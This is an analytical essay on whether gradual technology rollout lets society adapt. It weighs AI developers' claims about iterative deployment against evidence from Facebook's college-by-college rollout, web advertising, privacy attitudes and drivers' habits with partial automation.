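# Does gradual technology rollout produce societal adaptation?

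## The claim and how it is supposed to work

Gradual rollout means spreading a technology in steps, to a few users before many, in a weaker form before a stronger one, or in one place before the next. Societal adaptation means changes in behaviour, products, institutions or law, such as spam filters or speed limits, that reduce the harm a technology does at a given level of use. AI developers, especially OpenAI, argue that gradual rollout produces societal adaptation. They say that when a powerful technology arrives a little at a time, people learn its faults, companies fix them and governments write rules before mistakes become very harmful.

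The claim matters in practice because developers give it as a reason to release AI systems early rather than hold them back. It can also be tested, at least roughly, because social media, online advertising, smartphones and, more recently, chatbots all spread over years, and there is a record of which of their harms people dealt with and when.

### What the AI companies claim

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, set out the claim in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). The company uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. It proposed to release successively stronger systems on the way to AGI. It wrote that a gradual transition "gives people, policymakers, and institutions time to understand what's happening", experience the benefits and downsides firsthand, adapt the economy, and put regulation in place. It also said people could work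 out what they wanted from AI "while the stakes are relatively low".

The claim treats two mechanisms as one. In the first, the public and its institutions learn. In the second, the company learns by releasing a model, watching what people do with it and repairing the next one. Only the public's learning clearly depends on time. The company's learning needs users but not a slow rollout, and a hundred million users will probably show a developer its mistakes sooner than a thousand will.

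In 2023, OpenAI said it would "significantly change" its plans for continuous deployment if the downsides, such as helping malicious actors or creating an unsafe race between developers, came to outweigh the benefits. It also expected that a transition that started slowly would go quickly in its final stages, once AI could speed up its own development, and thought that slowing down then might be important to give society time to adapt.

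OpenAI releases successive AI systems early and learns from their use, a practice it calls iterative deployment. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) bases the practice on the view that AGI is one point along a series of ever more useful systems. On this view, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, so deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". If AGI instead came as one sudden jump, developers could learn little about it from today's systems, and the safe course would be to treat those systems with outsized caution, as OpenAI did when it at first withheld its language model GPT-2. The argument for iterative deployment holds only if the next system fails in ways similar to the last. OpenAI partly concedes this limitation, calling insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

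In 2026 the emphasis moved from time towards preparation. In *Our principles*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, still held that society must contend with each successive level of AI capability and that this "requires time" (Altman, 2026). But he now placed iterative deployment under the heading of resilience, and his examples were things that somebody has to build, such as countermeasures that work against any pathogen. Six weeks later, in *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) defined "AI resilience" as the people, institutions and technical systems that would let a society foresee disruptions caused by AI, absorb them, adjust and recover quickly. Their model was the car and its seat belts. They also wanted an international organisation that could slow the development of the most advanced systems when necessary, so that resilience could keep pace. This claim is weaker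 than the one of 2023, because if development may have to be slowed for resilience to keep up, releasing models one after another does not guarantee adaptation.

OpenAI uses historical examples to support the claim. Its *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) cites cybersecurity, where no single policy or company protected the internet, and a whole field of encryption, standards and emergency teams developed around it. In the same document, OpenAI says it does not expect ordinary adaptation or typical regulation to do much if superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, arrives at unprecedented speed. The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* cites the printing press, electricity and fire, though I would not give the fire example much weight. It says each brought rapid innovation, real risks and institutions racing to catch up.

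Fire-resistant materials came after cities had burned down. That sequence fits the theory that disasters drive adaptation at least as well as it fits the theory that time does.

The speed of ChatGPT's adoption is also awkward for this claim. Altman said of ChatGPT on television that "no other technology has ever been adopted by the world this fast" (Fortune, 2025). He said the rate of change worried him and that one could imagine OpenAI failing to give people time to adapt.

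Anthropic, the rival company that makes the Claude models, wants to slow the capabilities themselves. Dario Amodei, who runs it, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that capabilities should advance slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up. He asks of any such proposal how the extra time would be used. He thinks it would have achieved very little in 2023, because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He believes an extra year or two would be valuable now if researchers spent it on making AI systems behave as intended, and he expects more time to help public deliberation too. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he was proposing speed limits in legislation.

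Altman at first pushed back, arguing that the world should accept some misuse, scams and hacks in exchange for much larger benefits (Revell, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks*). Eight weeks later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in a commentary under the same title, quotes its principle that progress past successive thresholds "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place", and dismisses the whole proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Whether or not OpenAI is sincere, the principle requires more than a gradual rollout, because a developer can meet a schedule just by waiting but can't demonstrate safeguards that way.

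### Slow by nature

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reach a similar-sounding conclusion from a different premise. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy and society because diffusion is inherently slow. They divide the path from laboratory to society into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products, and adoption is a person or firm deciding to use one. Diffusion, as Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* summarises it, covers the changes to processes, organisational structures, laws and norms that support the new use. Each stage has its own speed limit, and a more capable model does not by itself change a hospital's procedures.

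How well this fits the evidence depends on what one measures, because people have tried AI quickly but come to depend on it more slowly. Electricity took about four decades to reach 70% of US households and the telephone about six, according to Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment*, which also finds that diffusion times have been shrinking. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* puts self-reported use of generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, at 62% in May 2026, but only a quarter of those users use it every day. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that 88% of organisations surveyed used AI in 2025, while the use of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, was still at an early stage. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference report that 40% of US adults used generative AI, but that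 it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, society has time to adapt whether or not developers space out their releases, and what matters is how society uses that time. They do not promise that society will use it well. In their follow-up newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that users change their behaviour slowly but predictably, whereas institutional reform is much more uncertain. Their example is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

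Slow institutions also hold back a technology where adoption needs their consent, as in a hospital or a court. But a teenager can open a chatbot account without anyone's consent, and institutions would still be slow to respond to any harm.

### Four things called gradual

The word "gradual" covers at least four arrangements, and evidence about one may say little about another.

Staged access restricts who may use a system. Staged release is a deliberate form of this, in which a developer gives a few users access, or releases a weaker version, before the full release. OpenAI expects to limit some future models to trusted users in this way. The extra time to adapt mainly benefits those with early access and anyone they warn.

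Taking small capability steps means making each model only somewhat stronger than the last, so that experience with one carries over to the next. This doesn't limit the size of the audience, so a company can take small steps and still give each model to hundreds of millions of people on the day of release.

Slow growth in users limits how many people a fault can reach at any given time. Developers control that growth only partly, through price and access. It also depends on habit, cost and the organisational changes that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

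In a place-by-place rollout, a technology reaches some towns or countries before others. Altman and Pachocki describe electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s, when cities had already had it for decades. Later places can copy the rules of earlier ones, but this doesn't help the first place to get the technology.

ChatGPT's models improved in steps, but its number of users grew at a speed that Altman called unmatched. Whether its rollout counts as gradual or sudden therefore depends on whether one is looking at capabilities or the number of users.

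### What counts as adaptation

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, define adaptation as lowering the harm to be expected from an AI capability without changing the capability itself or how far it has spread. They picture a causal chain. A developer creates a capability, it spreads to users, somebody uses it in a way that could do harm, an initial harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Measures that change what developers build or who gets it are "capability-modifying". Adaptation acts further along the chain, in three forms that they illustrate with spear phishing, the use of tailored emails to trick employees into giving up access:

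- Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or more costly. A company can make its employees' contact details difficult to find.
- Defence accepts that the emails will come and reduces their success, through staff training or by restricting who can open sensitive files.
- Remedy accepts that some emails will succeed and limits the damage. The company might keep false documents on its servers, so that a thief cannot trust what he has stolen.

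Under this definition, staged release is a measure that affects diffusion rather than a form of adaptation. Bernardi and colleagues classify it this way and recommend it because it gives society more time to adapt. If a system harms fewer people only because fewer people have it, society has not adapted, and the harm may arrive when access widens. Adaptation has happened when the same number of users suffers less harm than before.

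Bernardi and colleagues exclude changes to a technology's capabilities from their definition, so they would not count a developer retraining its model to refuse dangerous requests. Makers of social networks and phones keep redesigning them for years while people use them, so for these technologies it makes more sense to count such fixes as part of societal adaptation.

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a three-step cycle. Society identifies, forecasts and assesses risks; identifies and assesses possible responses; then implements the suitable ones and measures their effect, which starts the cycle again. They define resilience as the capacity to keep this cycle going. Time can help with assessing risks, since early information improves forecasts and a limited release lets people monitor use before it becomes general. But time alone does not ensure implementation. Bernardi and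 colleagues note that society took decades to adopt measures against smoking after its harms became widely understood. They hold that implementation needs shared awareness, capable institutions and sometimes international coordination, which a slow rollout gives society time to develop but does not itself provide.

### From harm to response

The cycle is easier to test when split into steps. First, someone has to notice the harm and attribute it to the technology. Bernardi and colleagues expect attribution to be harder for AI than for smoking, because AI's part in a harm is often indirect. Enough people then have to agree that the harm deserves a response, and a body with the power to act has to decide on one. Finally, people have to carry out the decision, and others have to enforce it against anyone unwilling to comply.

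Some responses don't require every step in this sequence. A student who learns to distrust a chatbot's references has noticed a problem, identified its cause and acted on it alone. A company that repairs its product needs agreement only among its own managers. A law needs every step, and careful debate by legislators doesn't help if enforcement fails. Extra time also helps some steps more than others. It gives people looking for harm more evidence, but it also gives opponents of a rule longer to organise and users longer to come to rely on the product.

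A simple model shows what slowness could buy. It is an illustration and not an estimate. Suppose that the response starts when use of a technology reaches a level N*, high enough for the harm to attract attention, and that it takes a time L to go from there to enforcement. Suppose also that use doubles every d. Use then doubles L/d times while the response is under way, so that

use at response = N* × 2^(L/d)

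Suppose L is 4 years. If use doubles every 8 months, it doubles six times in that period, and the response takes effect when use is 64 times N*. If use doubles every 24 months, it doubles twice, and the response takes effect when use is 4 times N*. Growth at a third of the speed therefore means a sixteenth of the use when the response takes effect, provided L is the same in both cases.

It may well not be. Legislators and managers attend to what looks urgent, and slow growth removes urgency. If L lengthens in proportion to d, the exponent L/d stays where it was: with a doubling time of 24 months and a response time of 12 years, use again reaches 64 times N*. The gain has vanished. In one way matters are worse, because people have used the unprotected product for three times as long. Total exposure during the wait is N* × (d / ln 2) × (2^(L/d) − 1), and it triples. (So does the period in which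 they enjoyed the benefits.)

An intermediate case seems more likely than either extreme. Let L = a + b·d, where a is the time that drafting, testing and hiring take however fast use grows, and b·d is the part that gets longer when growth is slower. Use at the time of the response is then N* × 2^b × 2^(a/d), so slower growth reduces only the factor 2^(a/d). The table uses a = 2 years and b = 3 for this case.

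| Case | Doubling time d | Response time L | Use at response | Exposure during the wait (years of use at level N*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth | 8 months | 4 years | 64 N* | 61 |
| Slow growth, same response time | 24 months | 4 years | 4 N* | 9 |
| Slow growth, response time partly stretched | 24 months | 8 years | 16 N* | 43 |
| Slow growth, response time fully stretched | 24 months | 12 years | 64 N* | 182 |

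The benefit of slower growth therefore depends heavily on how much of the response time is fixed. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello while an army cuts down his forest. In the model's terms this is a large, fixed L, and if Amodei is right, slower growth helps a great deal. The history of smoking hints at the opposite, since the response took decades even though the harm was slow and familiar, but this is only one case.

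The number of people in the world also limits real growth. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and over 800 million in October 2025, as Tech.eu reported that month. That is three doublings in about two years, or one every eight months, which is the fast case in the table. Six doublings would bring the total to 6.4 billion, more than three quarters of humanity, so growth could hardly keep that pace for that long. Saturation limits the harm from a late response, and therefore how much harm a slower rollout can prevent. It does not limit how often the same people use a system, what they trust it with, or how capable it becomes.

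### What a fair test needs

Slow responses to past technologies don't show whether gradual rollout helps societies adapt. If a law arrives fifteen years after the first sign of harm, the response was slow, but we can't tell whether a faster rollout would have hastened or delayed it. Successful adaptation doesn't settle the question either. In Britain, collisions involving pedestrians rose and then fell, and Bernardi and colleagues credit speed limits and safety campaigns with part of the fall in deaths. But because every adaptation happens after some time has passed, it is easy to attribute the effects of people's actions to the passage of time.

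A fair test compares rollouts of different speeds. The same technology may have reached some places faster than others, two technologies with similar harms may have spread at different rates, or one developer may have released some systems in stages and others all at once. The comparison must use harm per user or per hour of use, because otherwise the slower rollout would look safer just by having fewer users. It must also account for why the slower rollout was slow. If a regulator delays a technology by requiring permits and also inspects it, any fall in harm may be due to the inspections.

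Clean comparisons of this kind are rare, so an assessment has to rely partly on evidence about the separate steps. Suppose a harm goes unaddressed for ten years, and then a leaked document leads to a law within ten months. Legislators may have used evidence gathered during those ten years, or the delay may have contributed nothing. To tell which, one has to find out what people knew about the harm before the leak and how they learned it.

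## Detecting the harm of a technology that spreads slowly

Facebook opened to American colleges a few at a time between 2004 and 2006. This staggered rollout later let economists estimate the site's effect on students' mental health, which would have been much harder if every college had gained access on the same day. They published the estimate in 2022, when most American adults already used social media. A slow rollout can therefore produce good evidence of harm, but the evidence may not be available until after the technology has spread.

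### Facebook, one college at a time

Facebook began at Harvard in February 2004 and opened to the general public in September 2006. Until then, joining generally required an email address from a college on Facebook's list. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Braghieri, Levy and Makarin worked out when 775 colleges got access and matched those dates to 17 consecutive waves of the National College Health Assessment. The survey ran in comparable form from 2000 to 2008 and asked students about symptoms such as hopelessness and exhaustion, and about diagnosis and treatment for depression.

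Colleges that got Facebook early differed from those that got it late, so comparing them directly would be misleading. The economists used a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes instead of levels. Suppose students' scores worsen by 5 points between two surveys at a college that got Facebook in the meantime, and by 3 points at a college still without it. The economists would attribute the extra 2 points to Facebook. This is right only if scores at the first college would also have worsened by 3 points without Facebook, an assumption called parallel trends.

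After Facebook arrived, poor mental health rose by 0.085 standard deviations on an index combining all the survey's relevant questions. (A standard deviation measures how widely students differ from one another.) The standard error is 0.033, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.15. Braghieri and colleagues calculate that the effect is around 22% as large as that of losing a job, and that it corresponds to a rise of two percentage points in the share of students with depression, from a baseline of 25%. The effect is small for a typical student, but a small shift in the average can push a fair number of people over the threshold for depression.

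Students in the survey who had lived with Facebook longer also reported worse mental health. Their exposure ranged from zero to five semesters, depending on their college and year of entry. Five semesters of access raised the probability of a depression diagnosis by about 32%. If people adapted to Facebook just by living with it, one would expect the effect to shrink over those two and a half years.

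The most likely mechanism is unfavourable comparison with other students. After Facebook arrived, students thought their classmates drank more, but reported drinking changed much less. Their beliefs also became no more accurate. They seem to have mistaken what people chose to post for ordinary college life.

Braghieri and colleagues list several reasons for caution. Facebook in 2005 had no feed ranked by an algorithm, and people used it on computers. The symptoms are self-reported, and the results cover only college students. The economists also can't say whether many more years of experience would teach users to protect themselves, or whether the benefits of Facebook outweighed the harm.

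### Harvard and the community colleges

Facebook went to elite universities first and reached many community colleges late, so the order was not random. In *thefacebook and mental health trends*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Dean Eckles argues that this makes parallel trends hard to believe. Students in the first group of colleges already had worse mental health before Facebook existed, and the gap between them and the last group was about as large as the estimated effect. The design subtracts that gap, but when two groups start out so different, it's not obvious that they would have changed by the same amount without Facebook.

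The result also depends on keeping both extremes in the data. When Braghieri and colleagues drop the first group of colleges, the estimate falls to 0.059 with a standard error of 0.040, and is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. They replied to Eckles that dropping those colleges could bias the estimate downward, because their students had the longest exposure and probably the highest risk of mental illness. Eckles answered that a higher baseline risk is itself a reason to doubt parallel trends.

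An estimate of 0.059 is still about 70% of the original, and Eckles, who has worked for Facebook and Twitter, accepts that the two figures may not really differ. He also leaves aside an analysis in which the economists compare students at the same college, in the same survey, who had had access to Facebook for different lengths of time. That analysis doesn't assume that Harvard resembles a community college, and it also suggests harm. Modest harm seems most likely, though the evidence is weaker than the roughly 360,000 survey responses would suggest.

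### Evidence that waited

Most of the data was already years old by 2022. The comparable survey waves ended in spring 2008, and most of the dates came from copies of Facebook's front page that the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had saved in 2004 and 2005. In an interview with Tech Policy Press, *A Causal Link Between Facebook and Mental Health*, Braghieri said that he and his colleagues started the project when they noticed the mental health trends among young Americans, so they were looking for the cause of a problem that had already appeared in national statistics. Meanwhile, the share of American adults on social media rose from 5% in 2005 to 79% in 2019, according to the American Economic Association's *Social media and depression* (2022).

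The limits of older statistical methods may explain part of the delay. Around 2020, econometricians showed that the usual way of analysing staggered rollouts can give wrong results when effects grow over time. In a comment below his post, Eckles quotes the economist Scott Cunningham, who thinks the same study would have found nothing five years earlier. This seems too strong, because the headline figure of 0.085 comes from the older kind of model. The older method does miss the semester-by-semester pattern, in which effects grow.

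Facebook's rollout was slow across the country but abrupt at each college. By September 2005, the first 100 colleges had 86 users for every 100 undergraduates. The effect was measurable because each college changed quickly while others had not yet changed. If Facebook use had grown everywhere at once by a few percent a semester, there would have been no unexposed colleges for comparison and no sharp change to look for. The same problem arises when a chatbot improves a little for all its users on the same day. Place-by-place introduction is by far the most useful kind of gradual rollout for measuring harm, provided that someone records the outcomes.

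### Why small steps are hard to detect

Statisticians usually plan a study so that it has an 80% chance of detecting an effect that really exists, which they call 80% power. For two groups of equal size and the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of people needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ² ≈ 16 / δ²

where δ is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the full formula, and the rounded version comes from Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-squared over D-squared*. Because δ is squared, halving an effect quadruples the number of people needed.

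Suppose that a technology does harm of 0.085 standard deviations in total, but in equal steps, and that researchers test each step separately.

| Number of steps | Effect of each step | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.085 | 2,200 |
| 2 | 0.0425 | 8,900 |
| 5 | 0.017 | 55,000 |
| 10 | 0.0085 | 221,000 |

These figures assume that researchers can assign individuals to groups at random, but real rollouts are less informative. Randomly splitting 360,000 students in half would give a standard error of about 0.003. The Facebook study's standard error was 0.033, about ten times as large, mainly because students at the same college resemble each other and all got Facebook at the same time. With that standard error, the study would have had only about an 8% chance of detecting an effect of 0.017.

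Researchers can wait and compare outcomes before the first step with outcomes after the last. The effect is then the full 0.085 again, and 2,200 people per group may be enough. But if the steps took ten years, the comparison also includes the effects of everything else that changed in that time, such as a recession or a new habit of talking about mental illness. However large the sample, researchers need an unexposed group to separate those effects from the technology's, and there may be no such group left once the technology has spread to nearly everyone.

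This problem mainly concerns diffuse harm, which is small per person, slow, or hard to trace to one cause. Visible harm is sudden, traceable and borne by identifiable people. For example, people can see that a phone battery fire is a problem without a study of 2,200 people per group.

### Whether people notice gradual change

Most people learn of a harm by noticing that something has got worse, not from statistics. The evidence that they miss slow changes is uneven, although the idea is popular.

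The most relevant experiment has not held up and should carry no weight here. In *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) asked 76 people to approve or reject estimates of the money in pictured jars, and paid them more for approving high ones. The jars held about $10 throughout. For half the participants, the estimates jumped from $10 to $14 in the eleventh round, and for the others they rose by 40 cents a round. Gino and Bazerman reported that people were more likely to accept inflated estimates when the inflation was gradual. Bazerman later took part in a direct replication of one of the paper's studies, which failed. In 2025 he wrote on Many Co-Authors, a site where Gino's collaborators account for their joint papers, that he no longer stood by the paper's claims. Harvard had separately concluded that Gino committed research misconduct in four other papers, as The Atlantic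 recounts in *The Fraudulent Science of Success*, but she denies it.

Research on weather has produced better evidence. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) used 2.18 billion tweets from the continental United States to count how often people mentioned the weather in each county and week. At first, people commented more when the weather was unusually cold or when there was unusual humid heat. After about five years of similar anomalies in the same place and season, unusual cold no longer drew extra comments, and the extra comments on heat faded even faster. This pattern is consistent with people judging what weather is normal by what they experienced two to eight years earlier.

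People might have stopped commenting because they had adapted, for instance by buying air conditioners. To check this, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of tweets that didn't mention the weather. Extreme temperatures still made these tweets more negative after five to ten years of exposure. People had come to see the weather as normal while it still harmed them, which is not societal adaptation.

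Users of a technology may likewise stop complaining about a feature that still harms them, and a company or regulator that counts complaints would then record an improvement. But people can stop using an app, whereas they can't avoid the weather, and journalists and competitors have reasons to keep publicizing the app's faults. Popular Science's *Like a boiling frog, humans quickly normalize extreme temperatures* also notes that the tweets don't show that people changed their beliefs about climate change. Thermometers record warming even if nobody talks about it, but for many social harms the only record is what people report about themselves.

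How evidence is presented also affects how people judge a gradual change. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), Liu and colleagues showed people a town's climate history as either a chart of winter temperatures or a yes-or-no record of whether the lake had frozen each year. Both had the same underlying trend. Across experiments with 799 participants, those who saw the lake record judged the impact of climate change to be 0.40 standard deviations greater. According to *Informing the Boiling Frog*, people in follow-up experiments who saw the yes-or-no record were more likely to perceive a sudden shift, and agreed more on its year, even though the underlying change was gradual.

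Participants in the experiments only judged charts and did not have to act on their judgements. Still, the result suggests a harm that shows up as countable events, such as hospital admissions, will get attention sooner than an equal harm that shows up as a drift in an average. It also suggests that people will tend to see a turning point in what is only a trend.

### The dispute over teenagers

That tendency matters in the argument about social media and teenagers, which relies heavily on trends. Braghieri and colleagues note that the number of Americans aged 18 to 23 who reported a major depressive episode in the past year rose by 83% between 2008 and 2018. The psychologist Jean Twenge linked the decline in young people's mental health to smartphones and social media. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt made the fullest case in *The Anxious Generation* (2024), arguing that phones replaced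 play in childhood in the early 2010s and that social media harmed girls most.

Candice Odgers, a psychologist who reviewed the book in *Nature*, replied that years of research had mostly found small, mixed or no associations. She argued that where heavy use and depression do go together, the reason may be that troubled teenagers use social media more. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski had reported in 2019 that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being among more than 350,000 adolescents surveyed.

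That figure doesn't quite amount to a refutation. If half of a population is exposed to something that worsens the mental health of those exposed by 0.085 standard deviations, the exposure accounts for only about 0.2% of the variation, because people differ so much for other reasons. The same effect means two more students in every hundred with depression, by the estimate from the colleges. Haidt and his critics could therefore agree on the size of the association and still disagree about whether it is causal and how much of the national decline it explains.

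Experiments can provide evidence of causation. In 2025, Hunt Allcott and colleagues reported two large trials in which American adults deactivated Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 election. Their emotional state improved by 0.060 standard deviations without Facebook and by 0.041 without Instagram, compared with people who deactivated for only the first week. Participants in such trials know that they have quit, which may affect their answers. The trials also covered adults, so they provide only indirect evidence about 13-year-olds.

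For younger teenagers, the recent evidence leans the other way. Researchers at the University of Manchester followed about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 over three school years and found no sign that heavier social media use led to more anxiety or depression later. The study relied on pupils' own reports of their use, which are often inaccurate. It also compared more use with less, which does not address Haidt's main worry that a whole peer group moving online together also affects the child who stays off. The Facebook study captures effects on non-users because it compares entire colleges. But its estimate for depressive symptoms is close to that of an earlier experiment that paid individuals to leave Facebook, which suggests that effects through peers were not large, at least in 2005.

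The evidence favours a small average harm from social media, probably larger for some groups, over no harm or one that explains most of the decline in mental health. Braghieri and colleagues calculate that Facebook could account for about 24% of the increase in severe depression among college students between 2000 and 2019. They say this estimate rests on strong assumptions, including that Facebook's effect stayed the same throughout. Australia barred under-16s from having social media accounts while researchers still disagreed about the harm.

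### Who holds the data

The dispute has lasted partly because outsiders can't see what teenagers do online. The college survey didn't ask about social media, so Braghieri and colleagues knew whether a student's college had Facebook but not whether the student used it. To protect the colleges' privacy, the survey's owners also removed the exact date Facebook reached each college, leaving only the semester. Facebook held the log-in records that could have shown who used the site and how much.

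A platform can also run experiments that outsiders would struggle to run. By Lehr's rule, detecting an effect of 0.041 standard deviations takes about 9,500 people per group. Allcott and colleagues could recruit on that scale because Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, cooperated in the research. But Meta doesn't always publish what it learns. According to court filings that Reuters reported in November 2025, Meta ran its own experiment in 2020 and found that people who left Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. The company ended the project without publishing the result, and has said that the method was flawed. The method may have been flawed, since a week is short and the participants knew what they had given up. If Meta had released the data, though, other researchers could have judged the method in 2020 or run a better experiment.

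Researchers can lose access to data as a technology matures. Moore and colleagues could study billions of tweets because Twitter let researchers collect them, but the company ended free access in 2023. The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022, by contrast, requires the largest platforms to give approved researchers non-public data to study risks to society. Researchers could first apply for such data in October 2025, more than 21 years after Facebook began at Harvard.

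## What users learn from long exposure

Users can learn from their own experience of a platform without access to its data. If they get better at protecting themselves, harm per user should fall without help from researchers or legislators. The college students in the Facebook study showed no sign of this, but they had access to the site for two and a half years at most, whereas web advertising has existed for more than thirty years.

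### Banners, and adverts that don't look like banners

In October 1994 the website HotWired carried one of the first banner adverts, for the telephone company AT&T, and 44% of the people who saw it reportedly clicked on it. The usual rate for such adverts has since fallen to around one click per thousand views. The likely reason is what Benway and Lane called "banner blindness" in 1998. Benway's *Banner blindness* describes experiments in which people looking for a specific item on a web page often overlooked it when it was in a conspicuous banner. They missed banners near the top, away from the other links, more often than banners lower down.

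People learned this without a campaign or a law. Anyone who clicks on a dull advert finds out within seconds that it was a waste of time. But the fall in click rates probably exaggerates how much people learned. The first banners were a novelty, and pages now carry far more adverts, so each would get fewer clicks even if people noticed as many in total. People also take in adverts they don't click on. Usability News, a newsletter on web design research, cites a 1999 study in which 40% of people could recall an online banner immediately afterwards, against 41% for a 30-second television commercial.

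Users also learned a rather crude rule. Benway's participants missed the information in the banners even though they wanted it, so they had learned to skip things that looked like banners rather than to recognise advertising. Advertisers can get round that by changing how their adverts look. Search engines sold plain-text adverts, and the eye-tracking results in *Text Advertising Blindness* show that users missed information in text adverts on the right of the page more often than in those at the top. In 2016 Google removed the right-hand text adverts from its desktop search results and kept the ones at the top.

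Only 51% of British search engine users could identify the sponsored links in a page of results, according to the *Adults’ Media Use and Attitudes Report 2025* (2025) from Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. The figure was 59% among over-65s and 37% among people aged 16 to 24, who have never known a web without paid results. I wouldn't conclude that exposure makes people worse at this, since a 70-year-old may well have used search engines for longer than a 20-year-old. But most of the younger group couldn't identify sponsored links despite growing up with the technology.

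People also seem unaware that they have this problem. In Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026), 81% of adults were confident that they could recognise advertising. Confidence about advertising in general isn't the same as a test on search results, but the 30-percentage-point gap is large. The same release reports that 82% of online adults would respond safely to a scam email, down from 88% in 2022. Ofcom changed its survey methods in the meantime, so the decline may not be real, but the figures show no sign of improvement.

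### Giving up on privacy

Users can see an unwanted advert, but they cannot see a website selling a record of what they read. Any consequence, such as a higher price in an online shop, arrives later and without an explanation.

Joseph Turow, a communication scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, and his colleagues tested what Americans know about data collection in the Annenberg School for Communication's *Americans Can't Consent* (2023), which Facebook funded through an unrestricted grant. In autumn 2022 they gave 17 true-or-false statements to a nationally representative sample of 2,014 adults. According to infoDOCKET's *Americans Don't Understand What Companies Can Do With Their Personal Data* (2023), 77% got nine or fewer right. About 69% would have scored that low by guessing at random, though the comparison is a little unfair because people could also answer that they didn't know.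 Still, after nearly thirty years of the commercial internet, most people had little usable knowledge of how it makes money from them.

One item allows a rough comparison over time. In the 2022 survey, 56% didn't understand the term "privacy policy", and many of them thought it meant that a company wouldn't share their data without permission. In 2003, Turow put a similar statement to American adults with internet access at home, and 57% wrongly believed it. The wording and the populations differ, so understanding could have improved slightly between the two surveys, but not by much.

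More knowledge might not have helped much. Nora Draper and Turow call it "digital resignation" when people want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. In a 2015 survey by Turow, Draper and Michael Hennessy, 58% of Americans said both that they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online and that they had come to accept having little. The people who knew more about marketers' practices were more likely to accept a discount in exchange for their data. This makes sense if they thought companies would get the data either way.

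Draper and Turow argue that companies encourage resignation, for instance by writing privacy policies full of jargon. Whatever the cause, resigned users complain less but are no better protected, like the people who stopped tweeting about unusual weather.

### Drivers who learn the alarm

Drivers of partially automated cars learn quickly, but they learn the wrong thing. The car steers and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead, while the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is funded by American insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent people such cars for a month and filmed the drivers.

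In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) followed 14 people with no experience of partial automation as they drove a Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot. If the car sensed no movement of the steering wheel for a while, it flashed a light and prompted the driver to nudge the wheel. If the driver didn't respond, it added sounds, and finally it slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. The researchers counted 3,858 alerts over 12,161 miles on Autopilot.

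Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of alerts that stopped at the flashing light rose by 26%, from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while the rate of alerts that went further fell by 64%, from 4.2 to 1.5. The drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road before the car escalated the alert. In the periods around the milder alerts, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points. Some drivers began nudging the wheel with a knee. There were only 14 drivers, and one accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the exact rates are a poor guide to drivers in general, but the rise in mild alerts and the fall in serious ones are both consistent with drivers learning the system's timing.

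A companion study provides weaker evidence than its headline numbers suggest. For *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) filmed 29 drivers of a Volvo with a similar system, Pilot Assist. They split the drivers into three groups because software updates had changed the system twice during the project. The table shows the share of driving time on limited-access roads (mostly motorways) that drivers spent doing something else with their eyes and hands, such as eating or using a phone.

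| Group | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | No automation, weeks 1–2 | No automation, weeks 3–4 | Hours filmed with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 5.7% | 18.8% | 12.1% | 16.8% | 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 7.4% | 24.7% | 12.8% | 9.6% | 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 31.8% | 33.7% | 15.2% | 18.7% | 7.9 |

Distraction more than tripled in groups A and B. But the later figure for group B comes from about 36 minutes of driving by ten people, and the 95% confidence interval for group A's increase just includes no change. Group C used the system far more and was distracted about a third of the time from the start, which is a reason to worry about partial automation but isn't evidence of gradual change. Group C also had newer software and a training session that stressed the system's benefits, so it's hard to say why it differed.

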